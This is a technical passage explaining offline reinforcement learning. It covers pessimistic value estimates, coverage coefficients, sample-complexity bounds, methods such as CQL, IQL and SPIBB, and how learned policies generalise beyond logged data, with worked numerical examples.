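The minimum is small if at least one good policy has a reasonable score, but the maximum is small only if no policy is badly overrated. Suppose the best policy is worth 10 and has a score of 9, and no policy's score is more than 3 too high. The regret is then at most 1 + 3 = 4. Scoring a thousand bad policies 100 too low would leave this bound unchanged, but scoring one of them 8 too high would raise it to 9.

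For an offline learner, the options are policies and the scores are estimates from the log. Let J(π) be the true value of policy π, J∗ the value of the best policy, and u(π) a margin of error. Suppose that, with high probability, every policy's estimate is within its margin of the truth. A naive learner picks the policy with the highest estimate, and its regret is at most

min over π of [ J∗ − J(π) + u(π) ] + max over π of u(π)

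A pessimistic learner first subtracts the margin from each estimate. Its scores then never exceed the true values, so the maximum disappears. An estimate that was already too low by u(π) becomes too low by 2u(π), and the regret is at most

min over π of [ J∗ − J(π) + 2u(π) ]

The pessimistic learner therefore needs a small margin for only one good policy, while the naive learner needs a small margin for every policy. With 100 states and four actions in each, there are about 10⁶⁰ policies that always take the same action in the same state. A log can pin down all their values only if it covers every state and action they use. Buckman and colleagues argue that a naive learner will do about as badly in most real tasks as in the worst case. Good policies are rare, so the overrated policy it picks is probably a bad one. Even a practically unlimited log from a nearly optimal policy does not help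 the naive learner, because the values of other policies remain uncertain.

### A penalty that shrinks with more records

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Action A has an average reward of 0.60 over 900 trials, and action B has an average of 0.90 over four. A simple margin of error is 1/√n, where n is the number of trials.

| Action | Trials | Average | Margin | Average minus margin | Average plus margin |
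|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| B | 4 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.40 |

A pessimistic learner subtracts the margin and chooses A. An online learner that adds the margin to encourage exploration chooses B and soon finds out whether B is as good as it looks. If B's average stayed at 0.90 over ten trials, the pessimistic learner would prefer it too, but an offline learner can't run the six more trials needed.

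With a margin of 1/√n, the chance that a given action's lower score is still above its true average is at most about 14%. That is too high when there are many actions, because the learner will tend to pick one whose score is too high. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use a margin of

√( ln(2 × number of actions / δ) / 2n )

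where δ is the acceptable chance that any of the margins fails. For δ = 0.05 this is about 1.5/√n with two actions and 2.0/√n with a hundred, so a long list of actions requires only slightly more caution. An action with no records gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1.

The same paper shows that a single record can mislead a learner that ignores the number of trials. In its example, the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, while each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of these others was tried only once and happened to give 1, it has the highest average in the log. The paper proves that for any log size of 500 records or more, there is a problem of this general kind in which choosing the action with the highest average leads to an expected loss of nearly 0.3 relative to the best action. This can happen even when the best action makes up more than 90%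 of the log. With the penalty, the expected loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N as the total number of records N grows.

When there are several steps, the learner subtracts a penalty b(s, a) in every update:

Q(s, a) ← average logged reward − b(s, a) + γ × (average value of the logged next states)

Bootstrapping then carries the penalties back to earlier steps, just as it did with overestimated values. A route with five poorly recorded steps therefore accumulates five large penalties, while a well-recorded route accumulates only small ones.

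### Measuring coverage

How much data a pessimistic learner needs depends on how often the log contains what a good policy would do. Let d^π(s, a) be the share of its time that policy π spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted, and let μ(s, a) be that pair's share of the log. The concentrability coefficient of π is the largest ratio between them:

C^π = max over s and a of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

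The coefficient equals 1 if the log has exactly the mix of states and actions that π would produce, and is larger otherwise. It is infinite if π ever takes an action that the log cannot contain. For a single decision where the log consists of 90% A, 9% B and 1% C, the coefficients of always choosing A, B or C are about 1.1, 11 and 100, respectively.

A policy can be well covered even if nobody has ever followed it. In the road junction example, half the trips start at A and turn left at M, and the other half start at B and turn right. Each trip has two steps, so each of the four combinations of place and action makes up a quarter of the log. A policy that drives from A to M and then turns right spends half its steps on each of two combinations, so its coefficient C^π is 2. A guarantee based on C^π can therefore apply to a policy that stitches together parts of different trips.

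However, coverage can deteriorate quickly over many steps. Suppose the target policy follows one particular path for 20 steps, and any other action leaves it permanently. If the behaviour policy takes the right action 90% of the time at each step, it completes the path in about 12% of trajectories, so the coefficient is about 8 without discounting. If it takes the right action half the time, the coefficient is about a million. The worst cases for passively collected data arise in the same way.

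Single-policy coverage means that C^π is finite, and preferably small, for one policy of interest. If that policy is optimal, the coefficient is written C∗. All-policy coverage requires a small coefficient for every policy, including bad ones. Most analyses before about 2020 assumed all-policy coverage. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this requirement as often unrealistic, since nobody can change past data, and also unnecessary when the goal is to learn only one good policy.

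Ratios of frequencies are a crude measure when actions resemble each other. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes alternatives that compare features of the states and actions instead. Suppose a drug's effect is a straight-line function of its dose, and the log contains doses of 0 and 2 in equal numbers. The frequency ratio is infinite for every other dose. But two points determine a line, so the feature-based coefficient is finite. It is 1 for a dose of 1, 5 for a dose of 3 and 10 for a dose of 4. These coefficients can be trusted only as far as the straight-line assumption can, and the log cannot reveal whether the drug becomes toxic above a dose of 2.

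### How many records are enough

The main theorem of Rashidinejad and colleagues concerns a Markov decision process with S states, rewards between 0 and 1, and N records drawn independently from a fixed distribution. For any C∗ of at least 1, their pessimistic algorithm finds a policy π̂ with

E[ J(π∗) − J(π̂) ] ≲ min{ 1/(1 − γ), √( S C∗ / ((1 − γ)⁵ N) ) }

where π∗ is the optimal policy and ≲ means "at most, up to constant and logarithmic factors". The 1/(1 − γ) is the highest possible return, so the guarantee has content only once the square root falls below it. Bringing the expected shortfall down to ε takes on the order of

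N = S C∗ / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε²)

records. Ten times worse coverage requires ten times as many records, and halving the shortfall requires four times as many. The learner does not have to know C∗.

The researchers also prove a lower bound. For γ of at least 0.5, no algorithm can guarantee an expected shortfall smaller than the order of

min{ 1/(1 − γ), S / ((1 − γ)² N) + √( S (C∗ − 1) / ((1 − γ)³ N) ) }

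The shortfall depends on N in the same way in both bounds, and also on C∗ except when the log is close to expert data. The bounds differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² in the number of records. Suppose a problem has 750 states, as the AI Clinician had, with γ = 0.99 and C∗ = 10, and the shortfall must be at most a tenth of the highest possible return. With all constants and logarithms set to 1, the lower bound is about 70 million records and the upper bound is 750 billion. These figures are for the hardest problems of that size, and real ones may be much easier, but the figures show why a theorem of this kind rarely certifies a policy learned from a few thousand patients.

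When the log comes almost entirely from an optimal policy, the pessimistic algorithm's shortfall falls in proportion to 1/N, the rate for imitation, instead of 1/√N. This requires no advance information that the data came from an expert. Copying alone is less adaptable because, in problems with several situations and one decision in each, picking each situation's most common action can leave a loss of C∗ − 1 however long the log becomes. The most common action may be wrong in a minority of situations.

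For processes whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) shows that pessimism is the best one can do with a given log, up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps. The paper calls the learned policy the "best effort" that the dataset permits.

### Improving without covering the best policy

A learner can sometimes improve on the behaviour policy even when C∗ is infinite. At the road junction, the best policy goes straight on at M, which no trip in the log does, so C∗ is infinite. A learner that always turns right still raises the average return from 5.5 to 10, and it can establish this improvement from the log alone. Summaries of these theorems sometimes overstate them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* states that policy improvement is impossible without further assumptions when C∗ is infinite,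 which is false if "improvement" means doing better than the behaviour policy.

General proofs support the counterexample. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that, for a single decision, their algorithm does nearly as well as any covered action, whether or not that action is optimal. They note that their other results also allow comparison with any policy. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result when values are linear in known features. With enough data, their algorithm does about as well as any policy that the log covers well. If such a policy beats the behaviour policy by 4.5, and the theorem guarantees that the learned policy falls short of it by at most 1, then the learned policy beats the behaviour policy by at least 3.5.

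An infinite C∗ rules out a guarantee of coming close to the best policy. The same survey also includes a more careful and correct version of the claim, that no algorithm can reliably improve on the behaviour policy in regions where the log has no data. If the behaviour policy always takes the same action in each state, the possible improvement is zero, because no other policy is covered.

According to Che, nothing guarantees that a learned policy will do better than the best one "contained in the dataset". This is true if "contained" includes policies stitched together from different trajectories, but not if it covers only policies that somebody actually followed.

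### Staying close to logged actions

The penalties in these proofs require a count for every state and action, which neural networks do not provide. Practical algorithms use substitutes, and one of the oldest is to penalise a policy for differing from the behaviour policy. BCQ and TD3+BC both keep their policies close to the logged data. Buckman and colleagues call such methods proximal.

The basic flaw of a penalty on distance is that it ignores how much evidence the log contains. In the earlier example, doctors give a treatment with a 90% success rate to only 10% of patients, and one with a 10% success rate to the rest. Moving a share x of the patients from the bad treatment to the good one raises the success rate by 0.8x. If the penalty is x, it exceeds this gain, so the learner keeps the doctors' policy whether the log has a hundred patients or a million. With a penalty of 1/√n on each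 treatment, where n is the number of times it was used in the log, a hundred patients are typically enough for the learner to switch. The good treatment scores 0.90 − 0.32 = 0.58 after ten uses, and the bad one scores about 0 after ninety.

Buckman and colleagues prove that a distance penalty is a special case of an uncertainty penalty, one that assumes maximum uncertainty about every departure from the log. Their distance-penalty, or proximal, method becomes plain imitation when the penalty's weight reaches 1 − γ. With any positive weight, it may never reach the optimal policy, even with infinite data. They nevertheless acknowledged in 2020 that proximal methods were the only theoretically justified ones that worked with neural networks, because nobody could compute reliable uncertainties for a network.

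### Lowering doubtful values

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, leaves the policy free and changes the value estimates. To the usual squared error it adds a term that is small when logged actions have high values compared with all the others:

α × [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over the logged actions ] + ½ (Q(s, a) − target)²

The logarithm of the sum is close to the highest action value in the state. Training therefore lowers the estimated values of whichever actions currently look best and raises those of actions in the logged data. If an action that looks best is also in the data, the two effects largely cancel.

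With a table of values and a fixed target, setting the derivative to zero shows where the estimates settle:

Q(s, a) = target − α [ p(a | s) / β(a | s) − 1 ]

β is the action's probability under the behaviour policy, and p is its probability under a policy that favours high values by weighting each action by exp Q. When p = 0.5, the action's estimated value ends up 9α below its target if the action makes up 5% of the log in that state, and about 0.5α above if it makes up 95%. CQL can therefore slightly overrate a common action, but it lowers the estimate for any action that the learner would choose much more often than the behaviour policy did. If β is 0, no logged reward offsets the penalty, and in a table the estimate keeps falling. This does no harm if the policy would avoid the action anyway, but in a network where many actions share weights, it can disturb the estimates for other actions.

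CQL was widely used for years before there was a theory of how much data it needs outside the tabular setting. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, by Liu, Snyder and Wei, presents what they describe as the first such analysis.

### Never asking about unlogged actions

Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues proposed implicit Q-learning (IQL) in 2021. It avoids the question of what an unlogged action is worth by never evaluating one during training. The difficulty is that a learner which only averages over logged actions learns the value of the behaviour policy and not of a better one. IQL solves this with a lopsided average called an expectile. It chooses V(s) to minimise

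weight × (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

over the logged actions, where the weight is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ if it is below. With τ = 0.5 this gives the ordinary average. As τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best logged action.

At the junction M, where left is worth 1, right is worth 10 and both are equally common, V(M) is 1 + 9τ, which gives 5.5 for τ = 0.5, 9.1 for τ = 0.9 and 9.91 for τ = 0.99. The learner then uses r + γV(s′) as the target for the previous step, so the high value of turning right reaches the trips from A without any estimate for the road straight ahead. To get a policy, IQL copies the logged actions but gives more weight to those whose value exceeds V(s). It therefore never searches for the action with the highest output of the value network, a search that led other policies to the limits of what a robot could do.

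The lopsided average gives little weight to good actions that are rare in the data. If only one trip in a hundred turned right, V(M) with τ = 0.9 would be 1.75 instead of 9.1. A higher τ would bring V(M) closer to 10, but would also give more weight to actions whose estimates are high by accident.

### Improving on a baseline

A hospital with a working protocol may care more about not making things worse than about finding the best policy. In safe policy improvement, the existing policy is the baseline, and the goal is to find a new one that is, with high probability, at least about as good.

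This differs from maximising the lowest plausible value. Suppose the baseline is worth somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9, and an alternative is known to be worth 0.5. A learner that compares lowest values picks the alternative, 0.5 against 0.4, although this could lose 0.4. In 2016 Ghavamzadeh, Petrik and Chow proposed comparing policies within each plausible environment instead:

choose π to maximise the minimum, over plausible environments M, of J_M(π) − J_M(baseline)

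The baseline scores 0 in every environment, so the chosen policy's minimum is never below 0. The alternative's minimum is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so the learner keeps the baseline. As long as the true environment is among the plausible ones, the chosen policy cannot be worse than the baseline.

Solving this exactly is hard. In 2019 Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes published a simpler method called SPIBB, short for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping. If a state-action pair has fewer records than a set minimum, the new policy takes that action in that state exactly as often as the baseline does. The learner may redistribute only the remaining probability. For example, if the baseline takes A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only C has too few records, the new policy still takes C 20% of the time and gives the other 80% to the better of A and B.

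A penalty therefore makes the learner avoid an unfamiliar action, while SPIBB makes the learner take it as often as the baseline did. Copying the baseline makes sense if doctors have good reasons for giving a rare treatment to the few patients who get it. But if the log doesn't record those reasons, the new policy will give the treatment to the right number of patients but may choose the wrong ones.

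### When coverage is not enough

The theorems whose bounds depend on the number of states are of little use when almost every state in the log is different. Learners then need a function class, a set of candidate value functions such as all those a given network can represent. In ordinary prediction, it is enough for the set to include the correct function, and the amount of data needed then depends on the size of the set rather than the number of possible inputs.

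*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2022) proves that this does not carry over to offline reinforcement learning. The paper constructs a family of problems with two actions and two candidate value functions. In each problem, the candidates include the correct value function of every policy, and the all-policy coefficient is at most 16. Even so, any algorithm given fewer than on the order of S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of states, falls short of the optimum by a constant fraction of the highest possible return in at least one of the problems. With 10¹⁸ states, an algorithm therefore needs at least on the order of a million records to choose between two functions.

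In this construction, the log includes states that no policy can reach, and these create misleading correlations with the states that matter. The researchers call this over-coverage. They prove a second result for logs produced by real policies, which contain only reachable states. For these logs, the number of records must grow either with a power of S or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

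Even when evaluating a single policy, repeated fitting can diverge with infinite data and a one-parameter function class that contains the right answer. Jiang and Xie recall this 1996 result of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. A simple version has two states, both of which lead to the second. The learner represents their values as w and 2w, and w = 0 is correct because all rewards are 0. The target for both states is 2γw. If both are equally common in the log, the best fit to these targets multiplies w by 6γ/5 in each round, or by about 1.19 when γ = 0.99, so any error in w grows about thirtyfold in 20 rounds.

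The two targets are equal, but every function in the class makes one value double the other. Most positive results therefore assume Bellman completeness, which means that updating any function in the class produces another function in the class. This is much harder to ensure than including the correct value function. A larger network can represent more functions, but the update of each new function must also be in the class, so enlarging the class may break completeness.

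Small violations also increase the shortfall more offline than online. Golowich and Moitra define ε as the largest error by which the updates can fall outside a linear class. Their algorithm's shortfall grows with √ε, and they prove that no offline algorithm can improve on this in general. Online learners can achieve a shortfall proportional to ε. Leaving other factors aside, a violation of 0.01 therefore leads to a shortfall on the order of 0.1 offline and 0.01 online.

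If the aim is a high average reward over an indefinite period, a log also needs to cover the states that a good policy passes through at first and then leaves for good, even though they make up none of its long-run time. In *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025) prove that unlimited data on the states where a policy settles does not guarantee a nearly optimal result, since that data may not show how to reach those states. Adding a limited number of records from the earlier states is enough to guarantee one.

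### Four functions and no safe choice

A natural hope is that a learner which knows the optimal value function almost exactly must also know what to do. The lower bound in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* shows that this is wrong, even with a complete function class and good coverage of the optimal policy. The setup is as follows:

1. At the start, the learner chooses u or v. One of them pays 1 with probability ½ and the other with probability ½ + Δ, where Δ is tiny.
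2. The better action leads to a random member of a large group of states, W_B, and the other to a random member of an equally anonymous group, W_A.
3. Every state in W_B leads to a state called s_B, where action z pays 1. Every state in W_A leads to s_A, where z pays 0, one of the actions x and y pays 1, and the other pays −2.
4. The behaviour policy chooses u and v equally often and always chooses z at the end.

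There are four candidate value functions, because either u or v may be better at the start and either x or y may be the good action at s_A. All four assign a value of 1 to each intermediate state, because the best final action there gives a reward of 1. Their values for u differ by at most Δ, as do their values for v. The optimal policy takes the better first action and then z, and its coverage coefficient is at most 2.

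An optimal player could recover from the wrong first action by choosing the good action at s_A, and would lose only Δ. The learner can't do this, because the log contains no trials of x or y. Guessing between them yields −0.5 on average, so the safer choice is z, which yields 0. The learner therefore loses 1 + Δ by taking the wrong first action, even though the values of the two first actions differ by only Δ.

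A learner could find the right first action from the log in two ways. It could compare the rewards of u and v, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² records, or it could trace where each action leads. Each record covers only one step, so tracing requires matching a record of a first action leading to an intermediate state with a record of that same state leading to s_A or s_B. Such a match is unlikely before there are about √S records. With Δ = 0.001 and 10¹² states, both methods take about a million records. Complete trajectories would make tracing trivial in this version, but Liu, Snyder and Wei extend the construction to longer tasks where the number needed can still be very large.

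They also show that two rules which both sound pessimistic can lead to opposite choices. Suppose two value functions fit the log:

| | Value of x | Value of y |
|---|---|---|
| First function | 1 | 0 |
| Second function | 0.49 | 0.51 |

One rule picks the action with the highest minimum value, which is x (0.49, versus 0 for y). The other finds the function whose best value is lowest, which is the second, and picks that function's best action, y. If the first function is correct, y loses 1, whereas x loses at most 0.02 under either function. Some earlier methods followed the second rule because a set of optimal value functions does not directly give the value of any other policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei propose judging a policy by its possible losses across all plausible environments, and prove guarantees for this criterion when, for example, the best action is clearly better than the next best.

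### The costs of caution

In the example of A and B, the pessimistic learner chooses A, which yields 0.60. If B is worth 0.90, the learner loses 0.30 at every decision. Maximising the lowest plausible value also does not minimise the largest possible regret. In the example of the untried action C, minimising that regret required a mixture of both actions.

The experiments of Buckman and colleagues include a case of excessive caution. They trained policies on 500,000 steps from each of four simplified Atari games, varying the behaviour policy from nearly optimal to random. Naive learning did well on varied data and badly on data from a nearly optimal policy, while imitation did the reverse. The pessimistic method, which stayed close to the log, generally did well on both. But in Freeway it barely improved on imitation, even when the naive method learned to play almost perfectly from the same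 data.

The practitioner also has to decide how much caution to apply. Buckman and colleagues point out that choosing the penalty's weight by trying out the resulting policies requires the interaction that offline learning rules out. For a single decision, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for the size of their penalty is best for every kind of log. When the best action makes up most of the log, a very large penalty works best because it amounts to choosing the most common action. With more varied data, the same penalty would hide real differences in reward.

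Not everyone agrees that pessimism deserves its central place. *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) points to results in which pessimistic policies are optimal only under a special objective that accounts for how hard it is to estimate the best policy's value in each problem. It concludes that pessimism may have no special role in offline optimisation. This conclusion is compatible with the theorems that favour pessimism, which measure a learner's performance relative to the log's coverage. Someone who cares equally about problems where the best policy is poorly covered may prefer another rule, and someone with good grounds for assigning probabilities to the possible environments could maximise the expected return instead.

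The usual penalties also protect only against having too few records. In the example of drugs X and Y, where the log left out the patients' frailty, the penalties on both drugs shrink towards zero as the log grows. The pessimistic learner then chooses X, the worse drug, with increasing confidence. A larger penalty does not help, because both drugs have the same number of records. The learner would need a margin that reflects how strongly an unrecorded factor could have influenced the doctors, which cannot be estimated from the log.

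A cautious policy can also prevent its own errors from being corrected after deployment. If a hospital adopts the policy that always chooses A, its next log will contain thousands more records of A and none of B. Retraining on the larger log lowers the penalty on A and leaves B's at 0.50, so the learner chooses A again, by a wider margin. Unless someone deliberately gives B to a few more patients, the hospital will still have only four trials of it.

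## When a policy can rightly go beyond the data

Methods that count records are often too strict because they treat any untried action as completely unknown. An engineer can predict how far a new bridge will bend under a load no bridge has carried, because the same laws apply to it as to existing bridges. Similarly, a learner may have good evidence about an untried action if it resembles logged actions in the relevant respects, although it is difficult to know which respects are relevant.

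### One dose beyond the data

Suppose 300 patients have received a drug that raises blood pressure, 100 at each of doses 1, 2 and 3. The average rise is 6 points at dose 1, 12 at dose 2 and 18 at dose 3, with a standard deviation of 10 at each dose. A straight line through these averages predicts a rise of 24 at dose 4, which nobody has received.

If the response really is a straight line, the standard error of this prediction from the lower doses is about 1.5 points. A hospital would have to give dose 4, which does not appear in the log, to 43 patients to get an equally precise estimate directly.

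The log can partly test the assumption. If the response followed a smooth curve, the average at dose 2 would differ from the midpoint between the averages at doses 1 and 3. For a quadratic curve, each point by which the dose 2 average exceeds that midpoint puts the response at dose 4 three points below the straight line. The standard error of the midpoint check is about 1.2 points, so the check would probably detect a curve that put the response at dose 4 ten points below the line.

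Now suppose that any dose above 3.5 causes a dangerous heart rhythm. Nothing changes at doses 1, 2 and 3, so, as with the untried action C, the log is the same as before, and the midpoint check still passes. A hundred times as many records would shrink the standard error to 0.15, but the standard error measures only how precisely the records locate the line, assuming that the relationship is linear. We can use a log to test a pattern within the range it covers, but we need other evidence, such as animal studies or experience with similar drugs, to judge whether the pattern continues outside that range.

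### New levels of familiar games

A neural network picks up whatever regularities its design and training favour, rather than extending an explicit straight line. Researchers usually check whether these regularities are the right ones by running the policy in new situations. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) did this with Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. An online learner practised on 200 levels of each game, then produced a log of a million steps. The researchers used several offline methods to train policies on the log and tested them on both the old levels and new ones.

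The table gives average scores for three of the games, first on training levels and then on new levels.

| Game | Copying | Decision Transformer | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 12.4 → 7.9 | 11.4 → 1.5 | 7.0 → 2.2 | 8.5 → 1.7 |
| Maze | 9.0 → 4.5 | 8.7 → 3.9 | 7.3 → 3.0 | 7.5 → 2.7 |
| Starpilot | 20.9 → 17.7 | 14.4 → 10.7 | 26.4 → 22.4 | 24.1 → 22.9 |

Over all 16 games, every offline method did worse on new levels than the online learner, and plain copying did best among the offline methods. Copying also did best on a log that mixed expert play with play half as good. On that log, all methods had a similar average drop from old to new levels, so copying led on new levels mainly because it had learned the old ones better. With training and testing on a single level, offline reinforcement learning matched or beat copying on most games with mixed data, so the difficulty came with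 having many levels, including many to learn from.

Increasing the data from one million to ten million steps on the same 200 levels raised scores only slightly and left the gap between old and new levels about the same. Spreading one million steps over more levels clearly improved play on new levels, even though at the maximum of 100,000 levels each supplied only ten steps on average. Part of this gain may have come from better demonstrations, since the online learners that produced the more varied data had practised on more levels.

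The ranking of methods does not hold everywhere. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares methods on held-out tasks for teams of agents, and an offline reinforcement learning method did better than copying in all four of its environments. The paper suggests this is because its datasets contained a wider range of good and bad behaviour. That may not be the whole explanation, since copying also did better on the mixed log in Procgen.

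In these tests, the new levels came from the same generator as the old ones. A policy that does well on them has learned something about that generator, but it could still fail if the rules of the game changed. Researchers can use the log to help check the weaker assumption, that new levels resemble old ones, by setting some levels aside during training, but they can't use it to show that the generator will stay the same.

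### Errors in states the policy reaches itself

A policy can also meet new situations in a familiar environment, because its own actions take it there. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, measured how much this matters. They trained policies with IQL on six tasks involving mazes, a kitchen and a robotic hand, then let the policies continue learning online. Throughout, they compared each policy's actions with those of a nearly optimal expert in three sets of states:

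- states from the training data,
- held-out states from the same log,
- states that the policy reached when it acted.

In many of the tasks, online practice reduced the error in the states the policy reached but left the other two errors flat. The error in those states was also the best predictor of the policy's score. Park and colleagues conclude that current methods may already learn nearly the best policy they can for the states in the log, and that performance often depends on how the policy behaves in other states.

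The states a policy reaches change as the policy changes, so the error may fall because the policy acts better in unfamiliar states or because it learns to avoid them. Either way, a low error on held-out records was a poor guide to the policy's performance, as it was for the imitation policies that drifted from an expert's path.

More varied data helped here too. When Park and colleagues added more noise to the expert that produced the log, the learned policies generally improved, even though the logged actions became worse. They advise data collectors to prioritize wide coverage, especially around the states a good policy would visit, over consistently good actions.

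They also found cases in which moving beyond the logged actions improved results. IQL's weighted copying keeps its actions within the range of the logged ones, while a search like TD3+BC's looks for highly rated actions near the data. With the same method of estimating values, weighted copying scored 99 and the search scored 191 on logs of a simulated walking robot exploring widely. For a simulated cheetah, the scores were 71 and 101. The search was better or about as good in 15 of the 16 settings tested. Some of its advantage came from making fuller use of the records, because weighted copying can end up relying on a few highly rated ones.

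Park and colleagues then tried adjusting actions during use. Their simplest method replaces the policy's action a with

a + β × (slope of Q(s, a) with respect to a)

where β sets the size of the adjustment. If the policy proposes a steering correction of 0.5, the slope is 0.4 and β is 0.25, the adjusted correction is 0.6. This improved scores on many of eight tasks. The value network stays fixed, however, so nothing that happens during use can correct a wrong slope. The method assumes that in new states the value network is a better guide than the policy, which the log cannot establish for states it does not contain. Park and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee accuracy in such states without further assumptions about coverage or structure.

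### Building in a known symmetry

Sometimes the designer knows part of the problem's structure and can build it into the learner. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) study a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow that has to reach the centre of a circle. The shoulder can sit anywhere on the circle. Rotating the whole scene does not change the best joint movements, so a learner with this symmetry built in can apply what it learned in one position to all the others.

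Pessimism can break such a symmetry if the log covers different actions in different positions. Suppose actions A and B are both worth 10 in every position, and C is worth 6. The log contains A and C in the north and B and C in the east, and the learner subtracts 10 from the estimated value of whichever action is missing. Halfway between, its network averages the two sets of estimates, which gives A and B 5 each and C 6, so the worst action gets the highest estimate.

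| Position | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 0 | 6 | A |
| East | 0 | 10 | 6 | B |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 6 | C |

The learner makes a good choice in both positions it was trained on and a bad one between them. If it had subtracted 1,000 from B's value in both positions, it would have chosen A everywhere. This much larger error would have done no harm, because it would have been the same in both positions.

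Weltevrede and colleagues prove two results for very wide neural networks. First, if the pessimistic values respect the symmetry and leave a large enough gap between good and bad actions, the policy is very likely to be optimal in new positions, no matter how pessimistic the values are. Second, in some problems the policy fails with mildly pessimistic but asymmetric values and succeeds with symmetric values that are far more pessimistic.

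They tested this on the arm by training networks to reproduce pessimistic values in four positions, 90 degrees apart, and then evaluating them in other positions. The highest possible return is about 1.

| Largest amount by which a value is too low | Return with symmetric values | Return with asymmetric values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

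With an error of 1, both networks had perfect returns in the four training positions, so their returns differed only in the new positions. The score for the smallest error was probably low because the gap between good and bad actions was so narrow that small errors in the network could reverse their order.

A second experiment started from a log recorded in one position. IQL trained on suboptimal data averaged 0.32 across positions. Adding rotated copies of the records raised this to 0.61, and penalising the policy network whenever it gave different outputs for a record and its rotated copy raised it to 0.85. With expert data, the three scores were 0.49, 0.94 and 0.98.

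The researchers supplied the symmetry, and a log from one position could not have confirmed it. If a cable pulled the arm aside in some other positions, the records from the first position would not show it. Weltevrede and colleagues accept that their method may be limited to systems whose symmetries people know in advance.

### Practising in a learned world

Another way to extend the data is to learn how the environment works. A world model, usually a neural network, predicts the reward and the next state from the current state and action. A learner can train one on the log, then use it to simulate actions that nobody took and train a policy on the results. This adds the assumption that the model's predictions hold for those actions.

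Prediction errors build up over a simulated trajectory because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction. If every step enlarges the existing error by 10% and adds 0.001, the total error is about 0.016 after ten steps and 1.2 after fifty.

Optimisation makes matters worse because it selects plans whose value the model overestimates. Suppose a model is learned from driving records that include no trips across the central reservation of a motorway. The model may predict that a car can cross it without slowing down. A planner that compares thousands of routes in the model will find this shortcut and choose it over every real road, because none is as fast. This is the optimiser's curse again, applied to whole plans instead of single actions.

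Researchers often train several models from different random starting weights and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. They penalise actions on which the models disagree, or keep the simulated trajectories short. Disagreement is useful only if the models can represent the relevant possibilities. A hundred straight lines fitted to random samples of the records for doses 1 to 3 would give nearly the same prediction for dose 4, and none of them could represent the threshold at 3.5.

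World models can carry over to new conditions. *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022) reports that an agent with a world model, trained on random behaviour, performed as well in altered versions of two robot tasks as in the originals. The paper leaves open how to handle dynamics that do not appear in the data.

### Averaging over possible environments

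A Bayesian learner keeps many possible environments in mind. It starts with a prior, which gives each environment a probability before any data. It then raises the probability of those that fit the log well and lowers that of the rest, and the resulting probabilities are the posterior. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, define the aim as the highest average return under the posterior:

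J_Bayes(π) = E[ J_M(π) ], with environment M drawn from the posterior P(M | log)

A pessimistic learner would instead maximise the return in the worst plausible environment, or something close to it.

The best policy for this average generally needs memory. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state is enough to choose the best action. But when the learner doesn't know which environment it is in, the best action can also depend on what has happened since it started acting, because that history is evidence about the environment.

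One of the paper's examples is a driver whose records mostly cover main roads, with a few trips along side streets. Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes, and a side street has a 50% chance of being clear, in which case it takes 10.

| Strategy | Minutes if clear | Minutes if blocked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Side street, never turning back | 10 | 120 | 65 |
| Side street, turning back if blocked | 10 | 40 | 25 |

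Caution is right unless turning back is possible, in which case the side street is the better choice on average and takes at most ten minutes longer than the main road.

Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, APE-V, trains several value networks and gives them equal weights at the start of each episode. After each step, it computes each network's error by comparing its estimate with the reward and the estimated value of the next state. It multiplies the network's weight by exp(−error²), then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. If one of two networks has an error of 0 and the other has an error of 1, the weights move from 0.50 each to 0.73 and 0.27. The policy takes the current weights as an input, so its actions can change as evidence comes in.

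In one test, an agent had to leave a room with four doors, and a photograph indicated which one was unlocked. A policy without memory that misread the photograph would try the same locked door for the whole episode. APE-V learned to try another door, and it often succeeded even when only one of its networks had read the photograph correctly.

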